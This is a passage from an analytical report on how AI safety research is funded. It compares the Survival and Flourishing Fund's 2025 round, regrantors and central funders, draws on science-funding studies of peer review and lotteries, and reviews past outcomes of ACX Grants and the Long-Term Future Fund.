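| Encode, an AI policy group | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR AI, a technical research organisation | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

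The specialised tracks' different purposes explain only part of this. Applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources. The Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million must have gone to applicants who hadn't flagged theirs for freedom.

Matching pledges make some differences look larger. The algorithm raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted matching pledges, because it counted the outside donations they would have to raise. MIRI's $1,607,000 included a $1,392,000 pledge, which it could collect in full only by raising the same amount from other donors by the end of 2025. All but $20,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000 was also a pledge. Full funding for two of the Freedom Track's boldest choices therefore depended on donors outside SFF.

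The synthetic evaluator suggests what the same panel might have funded by averaging. It put 42% of its $3.58 million into three organisations: FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It gave nothing to 57 of the 88 grantees, including MIRI, PIBBSS and ACS Research. Because it chose alongside the human evaluators, it may have skipped some projects that already had enough money. Even so, this fits the earlier argument that a project with a few strong supporters does badly under averaging.

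### A range of causes or a range of agendas?

SFF's grants cover subjects as varied as fertility, longevity and DNA screening. By a rough classification of recipients' recent work, about 86% of the 2025 money went to AI and about 7% to biosecurity. But the AI grants were often for something other than alignment research.

The ten largest grants took 38% of the round's money. Recipients included AI Futures Project (forecasting), the AI Policy Institute (polling and policy), SecureDNA, Lightcone (an online forum and a conference venue) and Tarbell (journalism). Three of the ten, FAR AI, PIBBSS and Palisade Research, mainly do technical research or support technical researchers. MIRI also received one of the ten, but it has focused on public communication and policy since 2024, so its grant is weak evidence that the funders support unusual mathematics.

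Most of the 33 single-track grants also went to work other than alignment research, including training programmes, policy groups, biosecurity projects and a fertility company. The exceptions include Compassion in Machine Learning, which tries to make AI systems care about animals and other nonhumans, and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The evaluators seem to have disagreed more about which kinds of work would make AI go well than about which alignment agendas were promising.

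Agent foundations is a useful test because few researchers outside a small community work on it. Seven of the 2025 grants clearly paid for agent foundations or closely related theory. They totalled $1.67 million, or 4.9% of the round. Two went to the Agent Foundations Field Network. The others went to Vanessa Kosoy's research group CORAL, Sam Eisenstat's research programme, and the researchers David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth.

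Six of the seven theory grants drew on both the Main and Freedom Tracks, whereas most contrarian bets within SFF would probably have depended on one. All seven also received money from the synthetic evaluator, compared with 24 of the other 81 grants. The synthetic evaluator gave theory 9.6% of its money, about twice theory's share of the whole round. This doesn't prove that most evaluators liked the theory projects, because one enthusiast can raise an average, but six of the projects each had at least one supporter on each of two separate panels.

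This suggests that SFF supports agent foundations mainly because of who its evaluators are, and less because of its one-yes rule. Two of the four named Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, where much of agent foundations began. A committee of the same twelve people might well have funded several of these projects by averaging their judgments. The one-yes rule probably mattered more for PIBBSS and ACS Research.

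Manifund's regrantors also funded some unusual theory. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, which no other regrantor supported in the 2025 cycle. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $15,000 to the Groundless Alignment Residency. But Manifund's records show that the project Larsen funded and the acausal research project together received $120,000, about 6% of the cycle's $2 million. Forethought received three times as much, and a film about humanity gradually losing control to AI received $100,000. Small budgets and individual judgement produce variety, but mostly in people, formats and subjects rather than theories of alignment.

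### The range that central funders cover

A single funder can support many agendas if it sets out to. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.5 million in funding after a call restricted to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading AI models (*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, 2022). In 2025, it announced a much broader call and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. The accompanying guide, posted by Peter Favaloro, describes 21 research directions, including theoretical approaches to alignment, and about a hundred example projects.

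Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* also made it easy to apply, since the first step took only 300 words and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. Its list of 21 research directions shows that the central funder was prepared to consider more than one or two approaches, but it doesn't show which ones received grants. A researcher whose idea fits none of the directions may reasonably conclude that applying is pointless.

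The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), combines money from many organisations with one selection process, the reverse of SFF's usual structure. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 applications, from which expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the project's £27 million.

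The 60 projects draw on fields including mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero is developing an AI system that evaluates hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own.

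The research AISI funded is probably at least as varied by academic discipline as the alignment research in SFF's 2025 round. The two funders seem to reach different people. AISI attracted established professors who could bring methods from other fields, while SFF supported several individual theorists within the alignment community. AISI's shortlisting criteria included feasibility and team capability, which may count against someone with no institution and an idea that few people understand.

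Comparing how much these funders give to each research agenda is much harder. SFF describes all 88 of its 2025 grants as general support for an organisation, project or researcher. Coefficient's public database is incomplete and, according to Manifund, leaves out its large grants to Resolution and Redwood. Coefficient's portfolio would look very concentrated if an analyst put each of those grants in one category, but it could look quite diverse if the analyst divided the money among the research teams inside each organisation.

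A convincing comparison would have independent coders label each grant without knowing which funder made it, allow several labels per grant, and repeat the calculation with more than one taxonomy. This would take a small team a few weeks, and most of the data is already public.

### Who paid first for less popular agendas

The order in which funders started funding an agenda is better evidence of exploration than their current portfolios, because the first funder has the least information. For most agendas, public records show only part of this order.

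Developmental interpretability best supports the case for pluralistic funding. Four Manifund regrantors helped start Timaeus in 2023, before it had a track record. SFF supported it later, recommending $276,000 in 2025: $195,000 from the Freedom Track, $80,000 from Main and about $1,000 from the synthetic evaluator. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists only Manifund, SFF and EA Funds as the agenda's funders. By 2025, between 10 and 50 full-time researchers were working on it, according to the review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*. Small funders started and sustained a recognisable line of research, apparently without much help from the largest funder.

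Individual donors supported MIRI's theoretical work on agent foundations for years, but Open Philanthropy, a central funder, began funding MIRI in 2016, with $500,000, before SFF existed. SFF has since become an important source of money for theorists outside MIRI. Government agencies also fund this work. The review lists SFF, Coefficient, AISI and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as funders of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents and what it means for them to be aligned.

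Having several funders gives a small field some protection if one withdraws. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth, citing public statements he had made that it found contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant. The decision had nothing to do with his research, but a theorist with only one funder could lose a whole research programme this way.

A third agenda, brain-like AGI safety, gets its support from neither kind of funder discussed so far. Steven Byrnes studies how the human brain produces social and moral instincts, in the hope of building similar ones into future AI systems. The review names only the Astera Institute as a funder and estimates that one to five people work on the agenda. Astera is also the main funder of Simplex, a group studying the geometry of AI models' internal representations. So one foundation with its own tastes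 can keep an unusual agenda going without regrantors, tracks or a special voting rule.

These three agendas are known because somebody funded them long enough to produce public work, so they are not a random sample. Nobody has a list of the agendas that ended because every funder rejected them.

### Filling gaps

Pluralistic funders' grants may look different only because they avoid projects that Coefficient will pay for. Suppose two funders with $100 million between them agree that $80 million should go to well-known agendas and $20 million to obscure theory. The larger funder has $90 million and spends $80 million on the well-known agendas and $10 million on theory. The smaller funder sees that theory is still $10 million short and gives it its entire $10 million.

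Theory now makes up 100% of the small funder's portfolio and 11% of the large one's, although the two funders have identical opinions. The small funder's portfolio is less diverse by the Simpson index (zero, compared with 0.20), but it raises the whole field's index to 0.32. If the small funder had copied the large one's proportions, the field's index would have stayed at 0.20. A pluralistic funder can therefore widen the range of research with a narrow portfolio, so comparing the field with and without that funder is more useful than comparing portfolios.

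The gain shrinks if the large funder would otherwise have paid for more theory itself. The smaller funder's grants then free the large funder's money for something else, and the field's range may hardly change.

Regrantors often describe their grants as filling gaps. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people writing about AI and thought it had "fallen through the cracks" of existing funding. He saw no sign of adverse selection, where the applicants who reach a funder are worse than average because better-informed funders have already turned them down. Gavin Leech, another regrantor, gave $5,000 to Apart Research, a training and research group, and noted that three similar groups also struggled to get institutional money.

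Timaeus may have started in such a gap. In *New roles on my team*, the person who ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2023 estimated that it had recommended about $25 million in the previous year. With more staff, it could have recommended at least twice as much. Only one person there worked primarily on technical research grants. When the regrantors backed Timaeus that August, a lack of money from Open Philanthropy could have meant either that its staff disliked the idea or that nobody had time to study it.

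Whether filling a funding gap counts as exploration depends on the project. Funding an untested agenda that a large funder had no time to examine is exploration, though not necessarily a contrarian bet. Giving Lightcone more money when its usual funders reduce their support may be an excellent grant, but it is neither exploration nor a contrarian bet.

SFF's estimates suggest that a bigger budget would not go mainly to neglected research. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates how the panel would have allocated an extra $15 million. The largest addition, $1.21 million, would have gone to METR, a well-known organization that had already received $548,000 in the round. SecureBio would have received $950,000 more and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund $840,000 more. Timaeus would have received another $450,000,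 or 3% of the extra money, compared with its 0.8% share of the original round.

The METR result would make sense if evaluators had initially left a popular organisation to other donors, although they may simply have thought it could use a lot more money. Coefficient and SFF could separate gap-filling from real disagreement by each scoring the same applications as if no other funder would pay. If their rankings were similar, SFF would mostly be adding capacity. If SFF's evaluators ranked highly several agendas that Coefficient's staff would still decline, those agendas would be the contrarian bets that supporters of pluralistic funding have in mind.

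## What does science funding show about distributed review and lotteries?

Nobody appears to have published a test in which two AI safety funders judged the same applications. Science funders have come closer by assigning reviewers to proposals at random, choosing among good applications by lottery and letting individual officials overrule their reviewers. At least one foundation has had two sets of judges choose from the same applications.

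### Do reviewers mark novel work down?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a US medical school's grant competition. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

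A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical index terms, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of possible pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for other differences, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

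The experiment randomly assigned evaluators to proposals but couldn't randomise the proposals' novelty. The adjustment needed data on the authors' records, which were available for only 689 of the scores. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have contained only about ten. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

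The evidence on expertise is firmer, because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. They gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant pairings. If the school had used only the closest experts' scores, proposals would have moved by more than 30 places on average. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. Judges may therefore give lower scores to an alignment agenda close to their own work than to one they know little about.

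Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, studied an internal startup programme at a large drug company. Evaluators scored early-stage ideas on five attributes, then divided hypothetical money among them. They gave less to ideas with a mixture of high and low scores than to ideas with consistent scores. As a result, according to Krieger (2022), ideas that looked high-risk and high-reward tended to lose to safer ones. Venture capital firms use champion rules to fund such uneven ideas. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues found a similar pattern at a professional services firm, where panels favoured projects with some novelty over those with a lot.

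*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) is a much larger study of real grants. It examined 103,164 funding cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. Grants for more novel work won renewal more often, but riskier grants won it less often. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on four measures.

| Measure of risk | Drop in renewal rate |
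| --- | --- |
| Results that disrupt earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points |
| Extreme results, whether breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 points |
| A move away from the researcher's own earlier work | 6.9 points |
| A topic unlike what others in the field study | 4.0 points |

These measures depend on what the first grant produced, so they partly reflect whether the risky project succeeded. A panel that refuses to renew a failed project may be making the right choice, as in the bandit example. This justification is weaker when panels penalize researchers who changed direction. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to more citations in patents, which Azoulay and Greenblatt take as a sign that the penalty for risk is too large. They found a larger penalty for new investigators, and small AI safety grants often go to such people.

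In these studies, panels seem to accept moderate novelty but mark down ideas that are extreme, uneven or far from a researcher's previous work. Many contrarian proposals would fit that description, but most exploratory grants probably would not. The studies therefore don't support the complaint that panels dislike new ideas in general.

### How much do reviewers agree?

Reviewers may disagree because they have different views of what matters, or because their scores are very noisy. Adding judges helps a neglected idea in both cases, but when the scores are noisy, it helps a bad idea in much the same way.

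The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier estimates of a single reviewer's reliability: 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.26, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of about 0.5, and it takes nine reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

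Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. They looked for characteristics that explain disagreement and found mostly small effects. Reviewers of the same gender agreed slightly more. Specialists chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members, though Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues.

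That last figure is discouraging for a funder who hopes to add independence by recruiting a known contrarian. However, someone who backs one neglected school of thought would disagree with other reviewers only on the few applications from that school, and that disagreement would barely show up in this measure.

Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications for a set of European Union research grants. It suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were generally of high quality.

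### When one official can overrule the reviewers

At the US Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), outside experts review each proposal, but one programme director decides which to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Programme directors serve three-year terms, so they have little career incentive to make safe choices.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. To estimate what a conventional panel would have funded, they ranked each programme's proposals by average score and set the cutoff at the number of proposals the director actually chose. Of 165 completed projects, 55% ranked below the cutoff. The figure would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so they used the reviews but often departed from them.

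Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those that divided the reviewers. Each extra point in a proposal's best score went with a rise of 16 percentage points in its chance of selection, while its worst score made no clear difference. Directors were also more likely to fund a proposal if a reviewer had called it "creative", even after accounting for its average score. A former ARPA-E official recalls in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Attacks on ARPA-E Endanger US Energy Innovation* that most winners in a 2012 programme had a bad mark from at least one reviewer who was sure the idea would fail. That programme was outside Goldstein and Kearney's sample.

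The projects from below the line did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. But projects that would have lost out if ranked by their worst score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the reviewers who disliked them may have noticed a weakness.

The study shows that a funder can let one person override the average score without an obvious fall in short-term output. Similar results don't show that the directors chose better than a panel would have, because nobody knows what the rejected high scorers would have produced. Papers and patents in the first few years are also a poor test of long shots.

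The study is weaker evidence for having many judges. Each programme had one director, so an applicant whom that director turned down had nobody else there to ask. The findings are at least as strong a case for a foundation trusting its own specialists as for regranting. A closer test would be a "golden ticket", which lets any panel member fund one proposal that the others would reject.

### Partial lotteries

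A partial lottery chooses at random among the applications that reviewers judged good enough. The case for it is that reviewers agree more easily on what to reject than on what is best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for weaker applications, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap comes from the scale. Scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 did not, so two reviewers could give a weak application very different scores and still agree to reject it.

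Suppose a funder can pay for 20 of 100 applications, and a divisive project ranks 50th by average score. The project has no chance if the funder strictly follows the ranking. If 60 applications, including this one, pass a quality threshold and the funder picks 20 of them at random, the project has a one in three chance, the same as the project that ranked first.

A lottery's entry threshold therefore matters as much as the draw. In the earlier example of five independent judges, 84% of good contrarian projects fail to win a majority, so a lottery that accepts only projects with majority support would exclude them.

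Funders have set different thresholds for entering a lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to adopt a partial lottery, in 2013, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. Its reviewers remove the weak proposals, and a lottery chooses among the rest. But the Volkswagen Foundation reports that this process selects only three to eleven grants a year, too few to reveal much. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties at the funding line, according to *Funding by lottery*. This treats tied applicants fairly but doesn't help a project that most reviewers rank well below the line.

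A lottery could change who applies, who wins, or how novel the research is. Evaluations of three larger schemes cover applicants and winners much better than novelty.

| Scheme | Who applies | Who wins | Is the research more novel? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Academy small grants, from 2022 | Applications up from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round | Larger share for Asian and Black researchers | No results yet |
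| "Pushing the Frontiers", UK, from 2023 | Larger shares from minority ethnic groups and disabled people | No significant change | No measure |
| "Experiment!", Germany, from 2017 | More women in the last rounds | Women's share up from one in six to one in four | No measure |

The British Academy's scheme funds humanities and social science projects. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applicants pass its threshold and enter the draw. Before the trial, researchers of Asian heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards. They then rose to 19% of applications and 17% of awards. At the old ratio of awards to applications, they would have won 16% of awards. Nearly all of the rise in their share of awards therefore came from their larger share of applications rather than from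 the draw.

Earlier figures suggest that the draw had a larger effect. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reports that non-white researchers' share of applications rose from 25% to 35% and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. If the ratio between their share of awards and their share of applications had stayed the same, they would have received about 27% of awards. These figures cover a broader group and fewer rounds than the later ones, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

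The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC, 2025) funds the top-rated proposals in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme directly and draws lots among the next tier. White applicants' success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than other applicants', but a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12, so part of the apparent improvement was luck. NERC also simulated a draw among every proposal its reviewers considered fundable. Even that would have done little to close the gaps between groups, because a lottery can't undo the reviewers' earlier decisions about who enters it.

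Experiment!, run by the Volkswagen Foundation, is the most useful of the three for judging whether reviewers can pick the projects that will succeed. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff chose a shortlist of 80 to 120 risky research ideas, and two jury members assessed each one without knowing the applicant's name. The jury then picked its favourite 15 to 20. All the eligible proposals, including the jury's favourites, went into a lottery drum, and the foundation drew the same number again.

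About 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and the groups had similar numbers of articles and patent applications. If the jury had been good at identifying the best proposals, its choices should have done better than a random draw from the eligible ones. But the groups were small. With 60 projects in each, for example, the study could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. Publication is also a weak measure of success for a scheme that funds risky ideas, because a dull project can produce a paper when a brilliant one fails.

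In a survey of grantees, 84% of respondents thought that partial lotteries encourage researchers to submit risky proposals, though these respondents had all won funding. Encouraging such proposals may be the most important way for a lottery to widen exploration, because a researcher who expects a panel to reject an odd idea may never write it down. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) suggests a better test for schemes meant to encourage risk. It would compare the novelty of grantees' research with that of work by similar researchers who have conventional funding, and check whether any difference lasts.

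A German foundation for innovation in higher education tried holding a lottery first and reviewing only the applications drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* links the change to more women taking part and a lower estimated cost. A lottery at this stage gives a strange idea the same chance of a careful reading as a familiar one, though reviewers can still reject the strange idea afterwards.

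### When applicants judge one another

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies to a funding round also scores some of the other applications. Astronomers developed the method to allocate telescope time, and the European Southern Observatory has used it. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a conventional panel on the same proposals.

The trial took place in a Volkswagen Foundation programme for the humanities and cultural studies. The 323 applicants had submitted 140 proposals, and each applicant reviewed four or five of these. Meanwhile, staff drew up a shortlist for a panel of eight experts. The applicants selected ten proposals through their scores and the panel selected eleven, but only three were on both lists. The foundation had extra money to fund all 18 recommended proposals.

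The second set of judges chose seven proposals that the first had left out, but much of this difference may be noise rather than a benefit of pluralistic funding. When Butters and colleagues repeatedly resampled the applicants' reviews, an average of only 5.5 of the original ten proposals were selected again. A panel with exactly the same tastes as the applicants could therefore also have produced a rather different list. Differences between reviewers explained 20% of the variation in scores, compared with 9% for differences between proposals.

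The seven extra proposals were probably not contrarian bets either. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which helped run the trial, reports in *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver* that eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's final stage. The panel evidently saw some merit in most of them.

The way the foundation combined scores also worked against unusual projects. It ranked proposals by a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest scores. With roughly ten reviews per proposal, this protects applicants from a spiteful rival, but it can also remove the one enthusiastic score that a champion rule relies on. The foundation could have used the same reviews to find proposals with at least one strong supporter.

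The clearest benefit was that the average reviewer spent about 60% less time reading applications than under the conventional process, and nobody had to attend a panel meeting. Yet each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total. The method therefore spread the work of reviewing over many more people without reducing it. Among the applicants who responded, 83% of the winners and 60% of the losers were positive about taking part in future rounds that used the method.

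Butters and colleagues list gaming as a risk, since applicants can improve their own chances by marking rivals down. The incentive is much stronger in a small round. Suppose all applicants start with an equal chance and one of them could eliminate five rival proposals alone. In a round with 140 proposals and ten grants, that applicant's chance would rise from 7.1% to 7.4%. With 12 proposals and four grants, it would rise from 33% to 57%. In practice, other reviewers' scores would reduce the effect.

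### What carries over to AI safety funding

Distributed review would suit a large open call in AI safety better than a specialised one. Grantmaking.ai's 581 applicants would have gained almost nothing by sabotaging a few rivals, but a dozen theorists competing for agent foundations funding could gain a lot. The theorists would also recognise one another's proposals without names on them, so blind review like that in the medical school's experiment is hardly possible for much of the field.

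Knowing the applicants can help regrantors, but it makes the ARPA-E results harder to apply to regranting. ARPA-E reviewers scored each proposal's technical merit and potential impact separately from the team's qualifications. The first two scores helped predict which proposals directors would fund, while the qualifications score had little or no relationship with their choices. Regrantors, by contrast, often back a person they trust before the idea is clear. ARPA-E's record is therefore more informative about letting one expert judge an unpopular technical proposal than about letting someone fund a promising friend of a colleague.

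A lottery before review could give evaluators more time for each proposal. If a draw cut SFF's roughly 200 proposals to 50, evaluators could spend four times as long on each one. An unfamiliar theory would be much more likely to get a proper reading if it was drawn, but three quarters of the proposals would go unread, including some excellent ones. That is a large loss when evaluators can already recognise some strong applicants at a glance.

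A draw after review looks more promising. AI safety funders have made little use of lotteries, though Tallinn used some randomness to pick SFF's evaluators in 2021. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 applications and funded 33. The organisers could have chosen half of the 33 themselves and drawn the rest at random from all the endorsed applications, as in Experiment!. Comparing the two groups later would show whether the final round of choosing had picked better projects than the draw. Some results might also come sooner than in the humanities, because many small AI safety grants pay for about six months of work. The British Academy's grants last up to two years, so three years of its trial were not enough to assess the research. Experts might still disagree about whether the AI safety work mattered.

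The science trials offer little guidance on harmful projects, because a bad grant in the humanities or environmental science usually only wastes money. If two of the 91 endorsed applications would have done harm, drawing 33 at random would have funded at least one of them 60% of the time. A reviewer with private doubts about a project can normally favour another, but a lottery removes that option. The organisers would have to exclude risky applications before the draw and decide how many objections are enough to exclude one.

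## What became of the projects they funded?

Few AI safety funders have published what their past grants achieved. The fullest public record comes from Astral Codex Ten Grants (ACX Grants), which mostly funds causes other than AI safety. Scott Alexander runs it through his blog, with volunteer evaluators and money from several donors.

### Astral Codex Ten Grants

Alexander announced his first grants in late 2021. A year later he asked grantees to rate their progress out of 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average was 6.5, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*. Alexander listed 40 grants and published ratings for 33 of them. Of those ratings, 24 were above 5 and five were below it. He could not tell whether the grantees had been too pessimistic when they applied, were exaggerating their progress, or had done better than expected.

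Several of Alexander's grantees were lucky enough to get much larger grants from the FTX Future Fund. He thought this might be his programme's most important result, because it moved more money than his own grants had. The FTX fund collapsed soon afterwards. One team with FTX money was writing software to check the design of drug trials and rated itself 10 out of 10, but it later dropped the project and moved into AI safety research.

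Alexander asked grantees for updates again about three years after the first grants. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, 13 of the 40 entries have no new update from the grantee. Some of these projects were doing well. The Good Science Project sent nothing, for example, but Alexander found that its proposals for reforming US science funding had influenced Congress. On average, though, the grantees who sent no update had rated themselves 6.1 after the first year, compared with 7.0 for the others, so their projects were probably doing somewhat worse.

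The same post covers 33 grants from 2024, a year later. Four of those grantees sent no update, and Alexander couldn't find any trace of two of the projects. He gave no overall success rate for either round, and some results would be hard to classify. One grantee campaigned for Seattle to adopt approval voting, in which voters can support as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, apparently to block approval voting, and the rival unexpectedly passed. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call the grant a success.

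Alexander estimated the value of the first two rounds of grants. They cost about $3 million, and the startups that came out of them were worth about $50 million. An early investor might own 5% of such companies, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be startups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they were "worth" another $10 million. Alexander treats this only as a sanity check, and notes that one company, the prediction market site Manifold, accounted for much of the value. The 5% also looks generous, because Manifold received $20,000, which would buy a 5% stake only if the company were worth $400,000 at the time.

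### What Alexander thinks he got wrong

Alexander's main regret is ignoring his own doubts. When he liked an idea but couldn't see how it would lead to results, his doubts nearly always proved correct. For example, he funded an open-source vaccine group that produced a COVID vaccine and then mostly fizzled out. He thinks he could have predicted this.

Alexander was also disappointed that people with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder was a Yale graduate and former Google engineer, already had money from Open Philanthropy and went on to do some of the best work in the portfolio. Many of his readers with interesting ideas floundered, although Manifold was an exception. This counts somewhat against the view that small funders do best by backing people whom larger ones overlook. Alexander himself raised the objection that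 a grant to a well-connected founder may change less, because someone else might have paid, but he noted that Innovate Animal Ag did seem to need more money.

The lobbying groups impressed him most, though he had a reservation because lobbyists are good at sounding successful. Some other grantmakers had told him they feared that a lobbying group they funded, which seemed excellent, was doing harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

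### How few of the grants were for AI safety

Only seven of the 73 grants in the first two rounds were for AI safety, even counting a journalism fellowship and a lobbying group that also works on other risks. One reason is that Alexander passed AI applications to another funder. *Long Term Future Fund*, a wiki page about his blog, quotes him saying that the Long-Term Future Fund had volunteered to judge them and had more money and expertise.

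Two of the seven grants supported the same Australian lobbying effort, now called Good Ancestors. Alexander credits it with getting Australia's government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, and thinks this and its other achievements repay a substantial part of the cost of all his grants. Two other grants helped individuals start careers. One recipient now leads AI safety research at a university, and the other runs a student group in Buenos Aires. The rest went to the Tarbell journalism fellowship, Apart Research and a workshop on conceptual boundaries in AI safety. Only the workshop grant clearly funded work on a particular alignment idea, so ACX Grants provides almost no evidence about whether small funders pick good research agendas.

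In the 2025 round, Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes 39 of the grants, worth about $1.65 million. Four were clearly for AI safety and totalled $115,000, with more than half going to Good Ancestors. A $50,000 study of political bias in chatbots could count as a fifth.

The oddest grant was $5,000 of computing time to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well, in the hope that future models trained on them would behave better. Alexander had once suggested the idea as a joke. It looks like a cheap contrarian bet, but it's too early to judge any of these grants. Habryka and Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, were among the programme's AI evaluators, so not all of the evaluators were outsiders.

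### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who later became a Manifund regrantor, graded 23 Long-Term Future Fund grants at least two years after the fund made them (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, 2021). He relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two online forums. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

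| Grade | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, at least met expectations. If the six projects with unknown outcomes also did, the figure would be 74%. Sempere at first suspected that projects with no visible results had failed, but he followed up on some and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grants with unknown outcomes received 36% of the money, so a success rate weighted by dollars would be even less certain.

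Sempere kept most of his assessments private to avoid hurting grantees who had taken reasonable risks. One he published covers the $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI safety. Average views rose from about 20,000 per video to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant as more successful than expected. But he noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider changes in society, which he couldn't measure.

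These grades are also weak evidence about hits. A project with a 10% chance of an enormous success can hardly turn out "as expected", because it will usually disappoint and occasionally do far better. About 15 of 17 such projects would fail. Only six of the 17 projects that Sempere could judge fell short, so either most of the grants were less risky than such projects or his standard for success was modest.

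He also found that grantees with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better. Together with Alexander's finding about credentials, this suggests that funders who back unproven people should expect more failures. It doesn't show they should stop, since a rare success could be worth more when nobody else would have funded the person.

Sempere's results are now mainly of historical interest. The fund changed managers several times and has closed, and *Closing the LTFF* says the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement.

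### Later evaluations

Later reviews of the Long-Term Future Fund were narrower. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the fund for its strong applicants, good basic selection process and room for more money, but did not grade the results of past grants. The reviewers spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation they evaluated, including planning.

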